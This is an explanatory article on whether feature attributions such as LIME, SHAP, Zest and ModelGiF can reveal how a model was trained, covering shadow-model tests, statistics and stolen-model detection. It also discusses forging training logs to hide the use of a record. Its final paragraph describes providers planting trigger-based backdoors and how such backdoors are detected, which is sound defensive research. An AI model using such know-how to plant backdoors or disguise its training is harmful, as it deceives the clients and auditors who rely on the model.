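# Feature attributions as evidence of how a model was trained

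## What are feature attributions, and why might they reflect training?

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. They score each part of an input, such as a column in a table, a word, or a patch of an image, by how far it pushed the model's output up or down. Practitioners mostly use the scores to check whether a model relies on sensible features. Using them as evidence of how the model was trained is less settled. The scores might help show which data the developer used, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it included a particular record.

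The models discussed here are mostly classifiers, which take an input described by features and return a class or a probability for each class. To train one, a developer collects examples with known labels, picks a type of model with adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), and runs an algorithm that adjusts those numbers until the outputs match the labels well. The model's training history consists of the data, preparation steps, settings and starting model used.

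People can read a short decision tree directly, but they need separate methods to explain a trained neural network. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) calls a method post-hoc if it explains an already trained model without changing it. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known post-hoc explainers, are also model-agnostic, which means they work on any type of model by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. Each returns an attribution vector, a list with one signed score per feature.

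### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is based on the idea that a simple linear model may imitate a complicated one quite well near a single input, even where no simple model could imitate it everywhere. To explain a model $f$'s prediction for an input $x$, LIME proceeds as follows.

1. It perturbs the input. LIME makes many altered copies of $x$, each with a random selection of features switched off. In a text, switching off means deleting a word; in an image, greying out a patch of similar pixels; in a table, putting another value in the cell. A string of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which features stayed on in the copy $z$.
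2. It queries the model on every copy and records the outputs $f(z)$.
3. It weights each copy by proximity to the original, with $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
4. It fits a linear model $g(z') = w_g \cdot z'$ to the recorded outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count for more.
5. It reads the coefficients of $g$. These are the attributions.

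In symbols, the explanation is the solution of

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term penalises a bad local imitation and the second, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues limit by allowing at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. Explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop. Because the copies are random, scores can differ somewhat between runs on the same model and input (explainer noise).

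The same paper contains an early sign that attributions reflect training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word was a spurious signal, meaning a feature that goes with the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task. The researchers then removed many such words by hand and trained a second classifier. It did worse on the newsgroup test posts (88.6% against 94%) but better on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Crowd workers who saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side were good at picking the classifier that generalised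 better.

So the scores reflected a difference in how the data were prepared. But the researchers already knew how both classifiers had been trained, and the workers had to judge which one was better, which is easier than identifying what had been done to the data.

### SHAP and its background data

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the underlying idea with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who turn up that day. How much of the profit does employee $i$ deserve? The Shapley value averages the extra profit that $i$ brings over all the groups that $i$ might join. With $D$ for the full set of employees,

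$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction makes this equal to the average over all orders in which the employees could arrive.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats features as the employees, and the "profit" of a set of features as the model's expected output when only those features are known. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example in which a model outputs a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and essentially 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The expected output is 20 before either symptom is known. For a patient with both, learning of the fever first raises it to 40, and then learning of the cough raises it to 80,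 so the fever gets 20 and the cough gets 40. In the other order, the cough gets 20 and the fever gets 40. Each symptom's average over the two orders is 30, and the two averages add up to the 60-point difference between 20 and 80.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP replaces absent features with values drawn from a set of example inputs, called the background data, and averages the outputs. Chen and colleagues distinguish two ways of drawing these values. The marginal version draws them without regard to the known features. The conditional version draws only values that are plausible given the known features, so it can credit a feature that the model never uses if it is correlated with one that the model does use. This matters for questions about training because a conditional score mixes facts about the background data with facts about the model.

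The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so computing Shapley values exactly is usually infeasible, and several shortcuts exist. Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Tree SHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' shortcut for tree models, can use the number of training examples that fell into each branch instead of a separate background set. The attributions then depend directly on these training counts as well as on the model's behaviour. Two trees with identical predictions for every input may therefore receive different attributions if their training examples were spread differently over the branches.

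*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) surveys gradient-based attributions alongside LIME and SHAP. Gradient-based attributions score a feature by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it, so they need access to the model's derivatives. Integrated Gradients accumulates these responses along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input.

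### From data to weights to attributions, and back

A linear model shows the whole chain. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, with independent features. When SHAP knows only the features in $S$, the expected output is

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i E[x_i],$$

where $E[x_i]$ is the mean of feature $i$ in the background data. Adding feature $i$ replaces $w_i E[x_i]$ by $w_i x_i$, whatever else is in $S$. Every term in the Shapley average is therefore the same, and

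$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i]).$$

Lundberg and Lee give this formula, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it. (Lundberg and Lee print the starting value, from which the scores are counted, as $b$. For the scores to add up to the prediction it has to be $b + \sum_i w_i E[x_i]$.)

Suppose a lender scores applicants by $50 + 0.4 \times \text{income} - 6 \times \text{missed payments}$, with income in thousands. In the background data, the mean income is 45 and the mean number of missed payments is 1, so the starting value is 62. For an applicant with an income of 60 and three missed payments, the attribution to income is $0.4 \times 15 = 6$ and the attribution to missed payments is $-6 \times 2 = -12$. The prediction is $62 + 6 - 12 = 56$.

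If the developer fitted the model by least squares and the features are uncorrelated in the training data, each weight, including the $-6$ for missed payments, is the covariance of the feature with the label divided by the variance of the feature. Had the developer used records from a recession, when missed payments were a worse sign, the weight might have been $-9$ and the attribution $-18$. In its simplest form, the argument for using attributions as evidence is that the training data determine the weights, which determine the attributions. This holds only if the background data stay fixed. Raising the background mean income from 45 to 55 lowers the attribution for income from 6 to 2 without changing the model.

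Going backwards, the step from attributions to weights is easy in this example. Divide the attribution by $x_i - E[x_i]$, unless the applicant happens to be exactly average, in which case the score is zero for any weight. The trouble lies in the step from weights to data. Any dataset with the same means, variances and covariances gives the same weights, and so does the original dataset with every record entered twice. Some preparation steps vanish too. If the developer rescales income to have a standard deviation of one, the weight changes by exactly the factor that cancels the rescaling, and the SHAP value stays at 6. (Under a training method that penalises large weights, the cancellation fails and rescaling can leave a mark.)

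Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make a stronger version of this point for neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. The networks learn in small steps, each computed from the average gradient of a handful of examples, and a different handful can have almost the same average. They show that a developer can therefore take the log of a training run, replace every batch that contains an unwanted record, and get a plausible log that leads to the same parameters without that record. They call this forging, and conclude that parameters alone cannot prove that a developer left a record out. Attributions cannot prove this either, because identical models get identical attributions when the explainer, its random draws and its background data are the same.

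*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, the data points that imitate a given gradient to within $\epsilon$ fill a volume of order $\epsilon$, and that a random draw from natural data almost never hits one. A dishonest developer would therefore have to forge a gradient on purpose, and the odd data this requires may expose the forgery. The result is more reassuring about coincidental matches between parameters than between attributions, because attributions summarise the model's behaviour at a limited number of inputs and can agree where the parameters differ.

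Conversely, the same training history can produce different models. Least squares on independent features has a single solution, but if two features are exact copies of each other, weights of $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ all predict equally well, and marginal SHAP divides the credit differently for each. Forests and neural networks also depend on random choices during training, so models trained on the same data differ (retraining variation). In an experiment with ten planted spurious features, Ribeiro and colleagues kept training pairs of random forests until they had pairs within 0.1% of each other in validation accuracy but at least 5% apart in test accuracy. Because they selected pairs for this gap, its size doesn't indicate how large the effect typically is. Still, a difference between two models doesn't necessarily mean that their training data differed.

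### Scoring training examples instead

The similarly named field of training data attribution also links predictions to training, but it scores training examples instead of input features. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) defines its aim as measuring what a subset of the training data contributes to a model's behaviour at a given test input. For the loan applicant, feature attribution gives the 12 points lost to missed payments, while training data attribution would give the change in the applicant's score of 56 if one earlier borrower had been absent from the training set.

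The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that borrower. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation, and that influence functions estimate the answer from the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. Feature attribution and data attribution can share much of their mathematics. Zhang and colleagues point out that Data Shapley applies the Shapley formula with training examples as the players, which requires retraining the model for each subset. Some systems provide both kinds of score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that traces its output to input tokens and, separately, to training data.

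Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a known training set influenced the model, so an investigator who isn't sure what the training set was cannot start with it. Feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP need only some inputs and the ability to query the model.

### Four claims an investigator might make

"The attributions reveal the training history" can mean several things, and they differ a lot in difficulty.

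An investigator might claim that two models are related, for instance that one company built its model from another's. To support this claim, the investigator would need to show that the models' attribution vectors are closer than those of unrelated models, but wouldn't need to know what data the models were trained on. The vectors could also be close because both teams used the same public dataset, or because any competent model for the task relies on the same few features.

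To claim that a developer trained a model on a certain dataset, an investigator also has to rule out other datasets that would have led to similar weights. In the loan example, a second sample of borrowers from the same population would lead to similar weights, even if the two samples had no borrowers in common.

The claim may instead be that the developer skipped a preparation step, such as removing outliers or filling in missing values. *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning* (2025) studies such a case, where a researcher shares a copy of the dataset with noise added and a verifier uses LIME and SHAP to check the model and its preprocessing. Whether attributions can reveal a skipped step depends on the step. Rescaling the data for ordinary least squares leaves no evidence to find, but a step that changes what the model learns may leave a lot.

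The hardest claim to support is that the developer used a particular record, such as one patient's file. In a least-squares model with $n$ training records, removing one ordinary record changes a weight by an amount of order $1/n$, whereas drawing a fresh sample from the same population changes it by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 records, the effect of one person's record is roughly a hundred times smaller than the difference between two samples. An investigator who doesn't know the other 9,999 records is therefore unlikely to detect it in the weights, unless the record is very unusual. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a further difficulty, forging, in which a log built from a dataset without the record can account for the same parameters, up to a small error at each step.

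## How can attributions be turned into a test of training history?

A suspicious attribution proves little until an investigator knows how often ordinary models produce it. In the loan example, a score of −18 for missed payments would fit a model trained on recession data, but perhaps one in five models trained on normal data also gives a score that low. To find out, the investigator has to train models on both kinds of data and compare their attributions. Security researchers call models trained with a known history for this purpose shadow models.

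The method comes from research on attacks that infer private facts about training data. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes an attacker who wants to know the gender ratio in the training data of a model that classifies people by race. The attacker trains shadow models on datasets with different ratios, queries them all, and trains a second classifier to recognise the ratio from their outputs. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) gives the general procedure. The tester trains models $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and gives each a label $b_i$ for whether it has the property of interest. A function $\mathcal{F}$ turns each model into a list of numbers. The tester then trains a classifier on the pairs $(\mathcal{F}(f_i), b_i)$ and applies it to $\mathcal{F}(f_{\text{target}})$. In a test based on attributions, $\mathcal{F}$ is the explainer,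 run on a fixed set of inputs.

### The procedure

An investigator who wants to know which of two histories, A or B, lies behind a target model would proceed as follows.

1. Choose the reference inputs, a fixed set of inputs on which to explain every model.
2. Fix the explainer and its settings, including the number of perturbed copies for LIME and the background data for SHAP.
3. Train several shadow models with history A and several with history B, keeping everything else as close to the target as possible.
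4. Compute an attribution vector for each shadow model and for the target.
5. Compare the target's vector with those of the shadow models.
6. Calibrate the comparison by applying it to shadow models that share a history, to see how often it reports a difference between them.

The settings in step 2 include which model output to explain. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) used SHAP to explain the raw score of cancer classifiers and LIME to explain their predicted probability. For neural networks, the resulting SHAP and LIME values can have opposite signs, so Bensmail never compared one with the other.

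The architecture is the most obvious thing to match in step 3. *A Zest of LIME* (Jia et al., 2022) measures the distance between two models by joining each model's LIME weights over a set of inputs and comparing the results. *Bad Citrus* (2022) reports these distances for 13 classifiers of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. DenseNet-121 was 2.5 from DenseNet-161 but 5.8 from VGG-19. An investigator who assumed that training data caused the larger distance could be badly wrong. The attack described in *Lessons Learned* (2022) avoids this error by training several shadow models per dataset, all with the target's architecture.

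Step 4 doesn't specify how to combine many explanations into one vector. Joining them end to end keeps everything, but 500 inputs with 21 features give a vector of 10,500 numbers. Averaging them gives only 21 numbers but can lose the signal altogether. If the reference inputs have the same mean as the background data, the SHAP values of a linear model like the lender's average to zero whatever its weights are, so two very different models look identical. Averaging absolute values avoids this cancellation but discards the signs.

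### Four sources of variation

For reference inputs $X$, one can write the attribution vector of a model with history $h$ as

$$a = \mu_h(X) + r + e .$$

Here $\mu_h(X)$ is the average over all the models that training with history $h$ might produce, $r$ is this particular model's deviation from that average, and $e$ is explainer noise. Two vectors can differ because of the histories, the inputs, chance variation in training or the explainer's random draws. The investigator is interested only in the histories, but the other three differences also occur between models with the same history, so a gap no larger than they usually produce is at best weak evidence that the histories differ.

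Using the same reference inputs for every model removes the variation from inputs. Averaging repeated runs of the explainer shrinks $e$, whose standard deviation falls to a fifth after 25 independent runs. The investigator can't reduce $r$ in a similar way, because there is only one target model, and chance events in its training run, such as an unlucky shuffle of the data, affect every attribution computed from it. The investigator can only train shadow models repeatedly and measure how large such deviations tend to be.

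Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, used four tabular datasets to compare how much attributions vary when a model is retrained and when the explainer is rerun. They varied the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed, then redrew the background data with the model fixed, using five runs in each case. The training seed generally made more difference on the two small datasets (392 and 988 records), while rerunning the explainer made more difference on the two datasets with about 45,000 records. Keeping one background set throughout an investigation would remove part of this explainer noise but perhaps not all of it, since Hwang and colleagues could not control SHAP's random choice of feature subsets.

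Sometimes the models have to be explained on different inputs, for instance because an investigator wants to use only records held out of each model's training set. For this case, Bensmail makes three comparisons with equal numbers of patients: one model on two separate groups, two models on the same group, and two models on separate groups. If one model's most important genes differ as much between two groups of patients as two models' most important genes differ on the same group, the choice of patients could explain an apparent difference between the models.

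Another of Bensmail's experiments removes every source of difference between attributions except training history, which few investigators will be able to do. The models are logistic regressions with a penalty on large weights, which have a single solution for a given dataset and penalty. Bensmail computed their SHAP values without random draws and used the same 200 patients for all the models in a comparison. Any difference between the models' attribution vectors must therefore come from the strength of the penalty, which is a training setting.

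The claim also determines what an investigator should hold fixed. If the claim is that the developer used one specific file, the shadow models should be retrained copies that share that file. If the claim is only that the developer used recession records of some kind, the developer's sample will differ from the investigator's, and retraining on a single sample would understate how much models trained without such records vary. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) describes a design that suits this second claim, with shadow models trained on samples drawn from each candidate distribution.

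### An example with two histories

Suppose we want to know whether a developer removed outliers before training a lending model. In shadow models trained without the outliers (history A), the average attribution is 1.0 for income and 0.5 for savings. In shadow models trained with them (history B), the averages are 0.8 and 0.7. The distance between the two pairs of averages is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.283$.

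Whether that is a lot depends on how far individual models stray from their average. Assume that explainer noise is negligible and that retraining moves each of the two scores independently, by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. A natural rule is to assign the target to the nearer average. Points where the income score minus the savings score equals 0.3 are equally far from both averages, so the rule is to answer A if this difference is above 0.3.

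Among A models, this difference averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the threshold is $0.2/0.141 = 1.41$ standard deviations below the average, so about 92% of A models fall on the correct side. The same holds for B models by symmetry. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.47 standard deviations from the average, and the rule classifies about 68% of models correctly, compared with 50% by chance. In general, if the two histories are a distance $d$ apart, the rule classifies a share $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$ of models correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

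In practice, retraining is unlikely to vary the scores equally in every direction. If income and savings are closely correlated, one training run may put more weight on income and the next more on savings. A and B differ in this same direction, so the test would become much less accurate. If retraining instead raised or lowered both scores by the same amount, the difference between them would not change and the rule would be just as accurate.

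### Distances, discriminators and clusters

The nearest-average rule requires shadow models for both histories. An investigator who can reproduce only history A can still measure the target's distance from the A average and flag the target if that distance exceeds a threshold. In the example with $\sigma = 0.1$, a threshold of 0.245 falsely flags 5% of A models and catches about 72% of B models. The rule based on income minus savings, with its threshold adjusted to the same false-alarm rate, catches about 88%. Knowing history B helps because the investigator can ignore deviations unrelated to it.

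The choice of distance also affects what the test can detect. Bensmail and *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning* both use cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors, so (1.0, 0.5) and (2.0, 1.0) count as identical. If a training step mainly made the attributions larger, cosine distance would not detect the change.

A discriminator is a classifier trained to tell from attribution vectors which training history they came from. In the two-feature example, a single subtraction is enough. With hundreds of features, the right combination is too hard to work out by hand, so the discriminator learns it from the shadow models. A discriminator isn't always much better than a simple statistic. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes an attack by Shokri and colleagues that tests whether a record was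 in the training set. A classifier that used the whole explanation did only slightly better than a threshold on the variance of the explanation's scores.

Discriminators can handle more than two histories. *Lessons Learned* points out that for $k$ candidates, the investigator trains $k$ groups of shadow models and a classifier with $k$ outputs. But this classifier always picks one of its candidates, even if the developer did something the investigator never thought of, so it also makes sense to check that the target is about as close to the shadow models of the chosen history as those models are to each other.

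Clustering sorts the attribution vectors into groups without labels, which might help an investigator who has many models of unknown origin. Bensmail uses k-means, which forms a given number of groups so that each vector lies near the average of its group. Bensmail tries two to eight groups and gives each grouping a silhouette score, which is at most 1 and measures how much closer the vectors lie to their own group than to the nearest other group. If no grouping reaches 0.15, Bensmail does not split the vectors.

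The groups reflect the largest source of variation, which may be architecture rather than data. In the example with $\sigma = 0.3$, there would be no separate groups to find, because models from the two histories overlap so much that they form a single cloud with one peak. Even if the groups separate cleanly, we need at least a few models with a known history to identify what the groups represent.

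### Why 500 explanations are not 500 observations

In *Privacy-Preserving Model and Preprocessing Verification for Machine Learning*, the verifier explains every model on the same 500 rows and labels each explanation with the preprocessing steps used for that model. Each shadow model gives the discriminator 500 labelled examples. These examples all come from one training run and share the same deviation $r$, so they are not independent observations of a training history.

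Suppose the explanations of one model vary around that model's average with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the averages of models with the same training history vary around the history's average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of $n$ explanations from a single model then estimates the history's average with a variance of $0.1^2 + 0.2^2/n$. For $n = 500$, the standard deviation is 0.100. Treating the explanations as independent would give about $0.2/\sqrt{500} = 0.009$, which is eleven times too small. The 500 explanations estimate the history's average about as precisely as five explanations from five separately trained models.

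A classifier can tell two networks' explanations apart even when the networks were trained on the same data. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) trained networks with the same architecture on the same images of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. A logistic regression then identified which of two networks a SHAP explanation came from about 97% of the time, and standard significance tests on the explanations gave p-values so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Had one of the networks been trained on contaminated data, an investigator could easily have taken the 97% as proof that the contamination was visible in the explanations.

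All the explanations of one model have to go into the same set, either training or test. A random split of the explanations would put the same models in both sets, and the discriminator could then score well by recognising those models, without having learnt anything about histories in general. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) kept each model's explanations together in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which looked for traces of spurious signals. They trained 100 models with a planted signal and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for testing.

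Splitting by model also guards against overfitting when the discriminator has far more inputs than models. If an investigator has six models and joins each model's explanations into a vector of 10,500 numbers, a linear discriminator can almost always separate the models perfectly however they are labeled, even at random.

With so few models, a permutation test is a reasonable way to check for a difference between the groups. The investigator picks a measure of that difference and computes it for the true labels and for every other way of assigning the same labels to the models. The p-value is the share of all labelings that give a difference at least as large as the difference under the true labels. With three models per history, there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ labelings, so the p-value can't be below $1/20 = 0.05$ even if the groups separate perfectly. With five per history, there are 252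 labelings and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004.

These p-values are one-sided, so they require the investigator to have predicted the direction of the difference, for example that income scores higher in group A. Without a prediction, the test uses the distance between the two group averages, which stays the same when A and B are swapped. Every labeling then has a mirror image with the same distance, and the smallest p-values double to 0.10 and about 0.008. A test with three models per history would then never reach the usual 5% level, however many inputs the investigator explains.

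### From a positive result to a probability

A low p-value shows that the two groups of shadow models differ. For the target, the investigator needs to know how much likelier the result is under one history than under the other. This is the likelihood ratio, and it enters Bayes' rule as follows:

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{positive})}{P(A \mid \text{positive})} = \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid B)}{P(\text{positive} \mid A)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} .$$

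Suppose a test is positive for 90% of models whose developers left the outliers in (history B) and for 10% of models whose developers removed them. The likelihood ratio is 9. Even with this high ratio, most positive results are wrong if only 5% of developers leave the outliers in. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have history B, and 45 of them test positive, but so do 95 of the other 950. A positive result is therefore right in 45 of 140 cases, or about 32%. A negative result is much more informative here, since only 5 of the 860 models that test negative have history B.

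For a positive result to be right 90% of the time with the same prior, the likelihood ratio would have to be 171. If the test still detects 90% of B models, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the investigator would have to test about 600 held-out A shadow models without a single false alarm. After only 30, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Some attacks on single records work on nearly this scale. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes the Likelihood Ratio Attack, which trains hundreds of shadow models per record.

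Reporting only "positive" or "negative" also discards information, because a vector far past the threshold on B's side is stronger evidence for B than one just past it. In the two-history example with $\sigma = 0.1$, a vector exactly at the B average is about 55 times as likely under B as under A, which would raise a 5% prior for B to about 74%. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the same vector is only 1.6 times as likely under B. These ratios assume normally distributed variation, and a handful of shadow models is too few to check that assumption well.

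Testing the target again on new reference inputs strengthens a weak result less than multiplying the likelihood ratios would suggest, because every result comes from the same trained model. Three positive results with a likelihood ratio of 9 each would give a combined ratio of $9^3 = 729$ only if they were independent given the training history. If an unusual training run caused the first false alarm, it is likely to cause the next two as well. Positive results from separately trained versions of the developer's model would be better evidence, if the developer has any.

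## Can attributions tell apart models trained on different data?

Researchers developed the main methods for comparing whole models by their attributions in order to catch stolen models and to check whether developers had deleted data. These methods produce a single distance for each pair of models. A small distance may reflect common descent (someone fine-tuned one model from the other or trained it on the other's answers), shared training data, or just the fact that the two models compute similar functions. How much an investigator can infer about training data from a distance depends on which of these causes they can rule out.

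### How Zest measures the distance between two models

Jia et al. proposed Zest, which compares models by their LIME explanations, because comparing weights or predictions has drawbacks. Comparing weights doesn't work if the models have different architectures. Comparing predictions works for any two models, but the result depends heavily on which inputs the investigator picks.

1. Choose the reference inputs, by default 128 images from the training set.
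2. Divide each image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. According to *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023), a survey of methods for protecting models against theft, Zest uses the Quickshift algorithm for this.
3. Run LIME on each image with 1,000 randomly masked copies, which gives a linear model with one weight per patch.
4. Join the weights of all 128 linear models into one long vector, the model's signature.
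5. Compute the cosine distance between the signatures of the two models.

The patches depend only on the image, so each position in the signature refers to the same patch for every model, which lets Zest compare different architectures. The default settings take 128,000 queries per model, and the model has to return scores because LIME can't work with class labels alone. In the *Bad Citrus* comparison of image classifiers, the distances ranked similarly with 64 and 128 reference images, but the results differed more with 32.

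A small example shows how Zest differs from a comparison of predictions. Suppose there are two reference images with two patches each, and three models have these signatures:

- P: (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5)
- Q: (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.6)
- R: (0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2)

For every model, the two weights for each image add up to 0.7. If the linear models fit perfectly and have the same intercept, P, Q and R therefore give identical outputs for the complete images, so those outputs can't be used to tell the models apart. The cosine distance is 0.03 between P and Q but 0.52 between P and R, because R relies mostly on the patches that P largely ignores. Comparing the models' predictions on the masked copies would also reveal this difference, since Zest computes the weights from those predictions. Zest's advantage in this example comes from querying the model on more inputs than the two complete images.

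### From a distance to a decision

Whether 0.03 is unusually small depends on how close unrelated models tend to be. *Zest Model Distance*, the documentation of the method's code, recommends dividing by a reference distance. Suppose an investigator suspects that someone extracted one CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-20, from another, a ResNet-50, by training it on the larger model's answers. The investigator trains at least five pairs of models on CIFAR-10, each made up of a ResNet-20 and a ResNet-50, and averages the distances within the pairs. If the suspect pair's distance divided by this average is below 1, then according to the documentation the investigator can claim that the models are related.

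That threshold seems far too lenient. If the distances between independently trained models are spread symmetrically around their average, about half of all unrelated pairs have a ratio below 1. A stricter rule would require the suspect pair to be closer than every reference pair. With five reference pairs, an unrelated suspect pair would still pass one time in six. To cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, the investigator would need 19 reference pairs, which means training 38 models. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* notes that methods for recognising stolen models are generally sensitive to the choice of threshold.

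With a proper threshold, the ratio can be good evidence of common descent. The reference pairs have the same training data and architectures as the suspect pair, so shared data or architecture can't explain why the suspect pair is much closer. For the same reason, the ratio can't show that two teams used the same data. If they trained independently on the same data, we should expect a ratio of about 1. To claim that the data were the same, an investigator would also need to show that pairs of models trained on different datasets are usually further apart.

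The architectures have to match too, because they also affect Zest distances. *Bad Citrus* lists the nearest neighbours of ten classifiers. Under cosine distance, nine of them had a nearest neighbour from their own architecture family. When the distance was the largest difference in any single weight, all three ResNets had a DenseNet as their nearest neighbour. So the choice of distance can affect which models look related even when the explanations are the same.

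### Does Zest capture enough of a model?

Jia et al. report that Zest can detect stolen models and help to verify that data were removed. Song, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ModelGiF*, object that Zest and similar methods examine a model at only a few reference inputs, which may be too few to represent it well. Their alternative follows the model's gradient $F$ (how the output responds to tiny changes in the input) along a straight line from an all-zero input $x_0$ to each reference input $x_1$. Adding up the gradients along the way gives a curve,

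$$g(t) = \int_0^t F\bigl(x_0 + \alpha(x_1 - x_0)\bigr)\,d\alpha, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The distance between models $i$ and $j$ compares the directions of their curves for all $K$ reference inputs:

$$d(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \int_0^1 \Bigl(1 - \cos\bigl(g^{i,k}(t),\, g^{j,k}(t)\bigr)\Bigr)\,dt .$$

At $t = 1$, multiplying each component of $g$ by the corresponding component of $x_1 - x_0$ gives the Integrated Gradients attributions. ModelGiF thus compares attributions along a whole path, whereas Zest uses one explanation per reference input. For a linear model with weights $w$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so $g(t) = tw$. Each reference input then contributes $1 - \cos(w^i, w^j)$, and the path adds no information. The path can help only with models whose gradient varies with the input, such as neural networks. ModelGiF also needs the model's gradients, which an investigator can't get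 by querying the model through a prediction service.

Song and colleagues compared ModelGiF with Zest on 17 networks from Taskonomy, a collection of models for visual tasks such as estimating depth, finding edges and classifying images. Taskonomy's developers had measured how well a network for one task could be adapted to another. Song and colleagues checked how closely each method's similarities matched these measurements, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly.

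| Method | What it compares | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Zest | LIME weights | 0.359 |
| Attribution maps (saliency) | Gradients at each input | 0.619 |
| Attribution maps (ε-LRP) | Scores passed back through the layers | 0.682 |
| Attribution maps (DeepLIFT) | Scores passed back relative to a baseline input | 0.685 |
| RSA | Internal representations | 0.777 |
| ModelGiF | Gradients along paths | 0.830–0.835 |

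Zest did badly here, but a shortage of reference inputs is probably not the main reason. ModelGiF used 1,000 reference inputs for the figures in the table, but it still roughly matched RSA when it used only 16. (The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each of the 16 contributes a whole path of points.) The attribution maps also did much better than Zest, although Song and colleagues criticise both on the same grounds.

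A more likely reason is that Zest was applied to networks it doesn't suit. Jia, who led the work on Zest, and colleagues state in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) that it applies only to classification tasks. Most of the 17 networks are not classifiers, and Song and colleagues used only their encoders, the part that turns an image into internal features. The experiment also tested only whether a distance reflects similarity of function. A method could rank tasks such as depth estimation and edge detection correctly and still be unable to tell which of two datasets a depth model was trained on. The experiment also had no retrained copies of the networks to show how much the distances vary by chance.

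Song and colleagues also tested whether ModelGiF can detect stolen models, using copies made by fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights), transfer to a new task, and extraction. ModelGiF scored an AUC of 1.00 on all nine kinds of copy for CIFAR images and all eight for Tiny ImageNet, so every stolen model was closer to the original than every unrelated model was. SAC, the best competing method on the CIFAR models, scored 0.92 on the hardest kind of copy, where the thief adds adversarial training to avoid detection. The comparison did not include Zest.

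This is evidence that ModelGiF detects common descent, although Song and colleagues concede that the benchmark isn't large or hard enough for a thorough comparison. The result would be evidence about training data only if the unrelated models included some trained independently on the original model's dataset. Those are the models an investigator is most likely to mistake for copies.

### Models with a shared starting point

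If two models start from the same partly trained network, an investigator can look for differences that arose in later training. Jia and colleagues use this idea to protect clients who pay cloud providers to train their models. A dishonest provider might plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small white square, appears in the image. To catch this, the client sends the same partly trained model and instructions to several providers and measures the Zest distances between the models they return.

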